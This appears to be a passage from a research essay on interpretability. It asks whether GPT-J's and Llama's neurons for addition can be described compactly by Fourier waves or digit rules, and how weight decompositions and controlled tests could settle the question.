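Some of the remaining activity may be noise. When researchers removed everything except five frequencies from a small network trained on modular addition, its performance improved. In a language model, the extra activity could also serve other tasks. A description of addition can leave out noise and activity for other tasks if the model adds equally well without them. The GPT-J fits haven't met that condition, so noise can't explain all of the missing performance.

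Some of the missing performance may come from periods that the GPT-J formula leaves out. It has no waves with periods of 20, 50 or 200, although Feucht and colleagues found periods of 20 and 50 in Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed a period of 200 in GPT-J's own neurons. Each added period requires six more numbers per neuron, so adding all three would bring the description to 45 numbers per neuron and about 206,000 in total, still 91 times fewer than the input weights. Refitting the neurons with these periods would show how much of the missing performance they recover.

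In Llama, some waves with both long and short periods seem to be missing. The 28 neurons in layer 18 probably leave out some with long periods. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes only for whole-number periods, so they could not have found the waves with periods of 3.3 and 2.5 that a sharp last-digit rule contains, though Zhou and colleagues had seen a peak near 2.5 in the logits of other models.

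The unexplained part could also come from describing neurons individually instead of in groups. None of the six neurons with period 5 has to point to the right answer, because only their combined contribution has to. Labeling them individually gives six imperfect rules, but the group can be described simply as pointing to the answer's remainder when divided by 5. Neurons without a label may likewise belong to a group that nobody has identified.

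Failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. The digits of π pass ordinary tests for randomness, but a short program produces them. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can compute this length. Researchers can show that no formula of a given type and length fits GPT-J's neurons, but they can't rule out every short description.

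However, if any remainder could turn out to have a hidden pattern, no experiment could ever count against the claim that a short description exists. That claim is worth testing only when someone proposes a particular form for the description, such as a fixed set of periods with a fixed relationship between the neurons.

### Decomposing weights instead of neurons

A better choice of units might come from the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method that divides each weight matrix into simple pieces,

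$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where piece $c$ measures how much of direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes direction $u_c$ in proportion. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each input. Training favours decompositions that need few pieces at a time. It also uses an adversary that looks for the most damaging way to remove the other pieces, fully or partly, and requires the output to stay nearly the same.

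Without the adversary, a decomposition could amount to a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a separate component for every input, each reproducing the model's output on that input alone. For two-digit addition, this would mean 10,000 components that match every answer without explaining how the model computes it. These components would fail the adversarial test because they would interfere with each other when several were active together.

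The same requirement should discourage the method from splitting a circle into ten pieces, one for each digit, as a sparse dictionary tends to do. The digits 4 and 5 are 36° apart on the circle, so a piece that reads the direction of 4 would respond to 5 at 81% of its full strength, and removing that piece would change the output for 5.

The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and traced how it chooses "his" or "her" and how it closes brackets. They also edited its predictions of emoticons by hand, but they haven't applied the method to arithmetic. The two accounts of addition predict different decompositions. Every sum has a position on every circle, so pieces that handle a circle should matter for nearly all sums, whereas a piece for "the result ends in 5" should matter for only about a tenth of them.

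Even that result would have to be treated with caution, because the published decomposition is not very robust. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far the output probabilities moved when an adversary removed supposedly unimportant pieces. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers don't think complete robustness is necessary, since some of these combinations would hardly ever occur in practice, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

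Bushnaq and colleagues look for the shortest description of the weights that a model uses on an input. A short description of the weights doesn't guarantee a short description of what the model computes, because two short pieces can interact in a complicated way at a neuron's nonlinear function. The researchers say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) offers a more explicit format, which lists the direction each component reads, when the component matters and the direction it writes. This format could express either a rule or a wave, but it doesn't by itself determine which description is shorter.

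### What a decisive test would measure

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) provides a template for testing this on small models. It studies networks trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. The researchers kept only the average of the MLP's activations and five Fourier components, then checked whether the network could still solve the task. When they removed those five components instead, accuracy fell by at least 98.7 percentage points. They conclude that the components are sufficient and necessary. They did not expect the same components to work for choosing the larger of two numbers, because that task depends on order, not on a sum.

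In a pretrained model, the test would have to cover all the late MLPs at once, so that intact layers could not compensate for what the description missed. Researchers would choose the periods and fit the waves on some pairs of operands, then test them on others. They would also have to replace the neurons' output vectors with a fitted pattern, because otherwise the description would leave out half of the weights.

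Testing the wave description would require comparing it with other descriptions of equal length. One could use the heuristic labels, with a strength for each neuron and rule. Another could use waves with arbitrary periods, and a third could use the strongest principal components. If waves with decimal periods did no better than waves with arbitrary periods, their success would come from the flexibility of waves rather than from a match with the model's method.

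The score should include the logits of wrong answers and the effects of removing neurons in combinations not used for fitting. For sums ending in 5, for instance, the wave account predicts more support for answers ending in 4 than for answers ending in 8, while a set of independent digit rules predicts no difference. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two accounts, because both give the same answer.

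It would also help to measure performance across a range of description lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest something similar for their decompositions, with short descriptions that cover the most important parts and longer ones that recover the model's full performance. If performance rose quickly with length and then levelled off near that of the intact model, that would be evidence for a short description. A slow rise that continued until the description included nearly every neuron would be evidence that the contributions can only be listed, at least for the types of description tested.

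Measuring how the neurons' inputs relate to their outputs may be the most informative next step. In the small modular network with an integral description, the phase of each neuron's output wave is almost exactly twice that of its input wave, so one formula can replace hundreds of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a GPT-J neuron often reads and writes with the same period, but they didn't report a rule for the phases. If such a rule held within each period, the description would not have to grow with the number of neurons. Comparing Llama 3 8B with the 70B version could test this, because the same rule would have to describe both models even though the larger one has more neurons.
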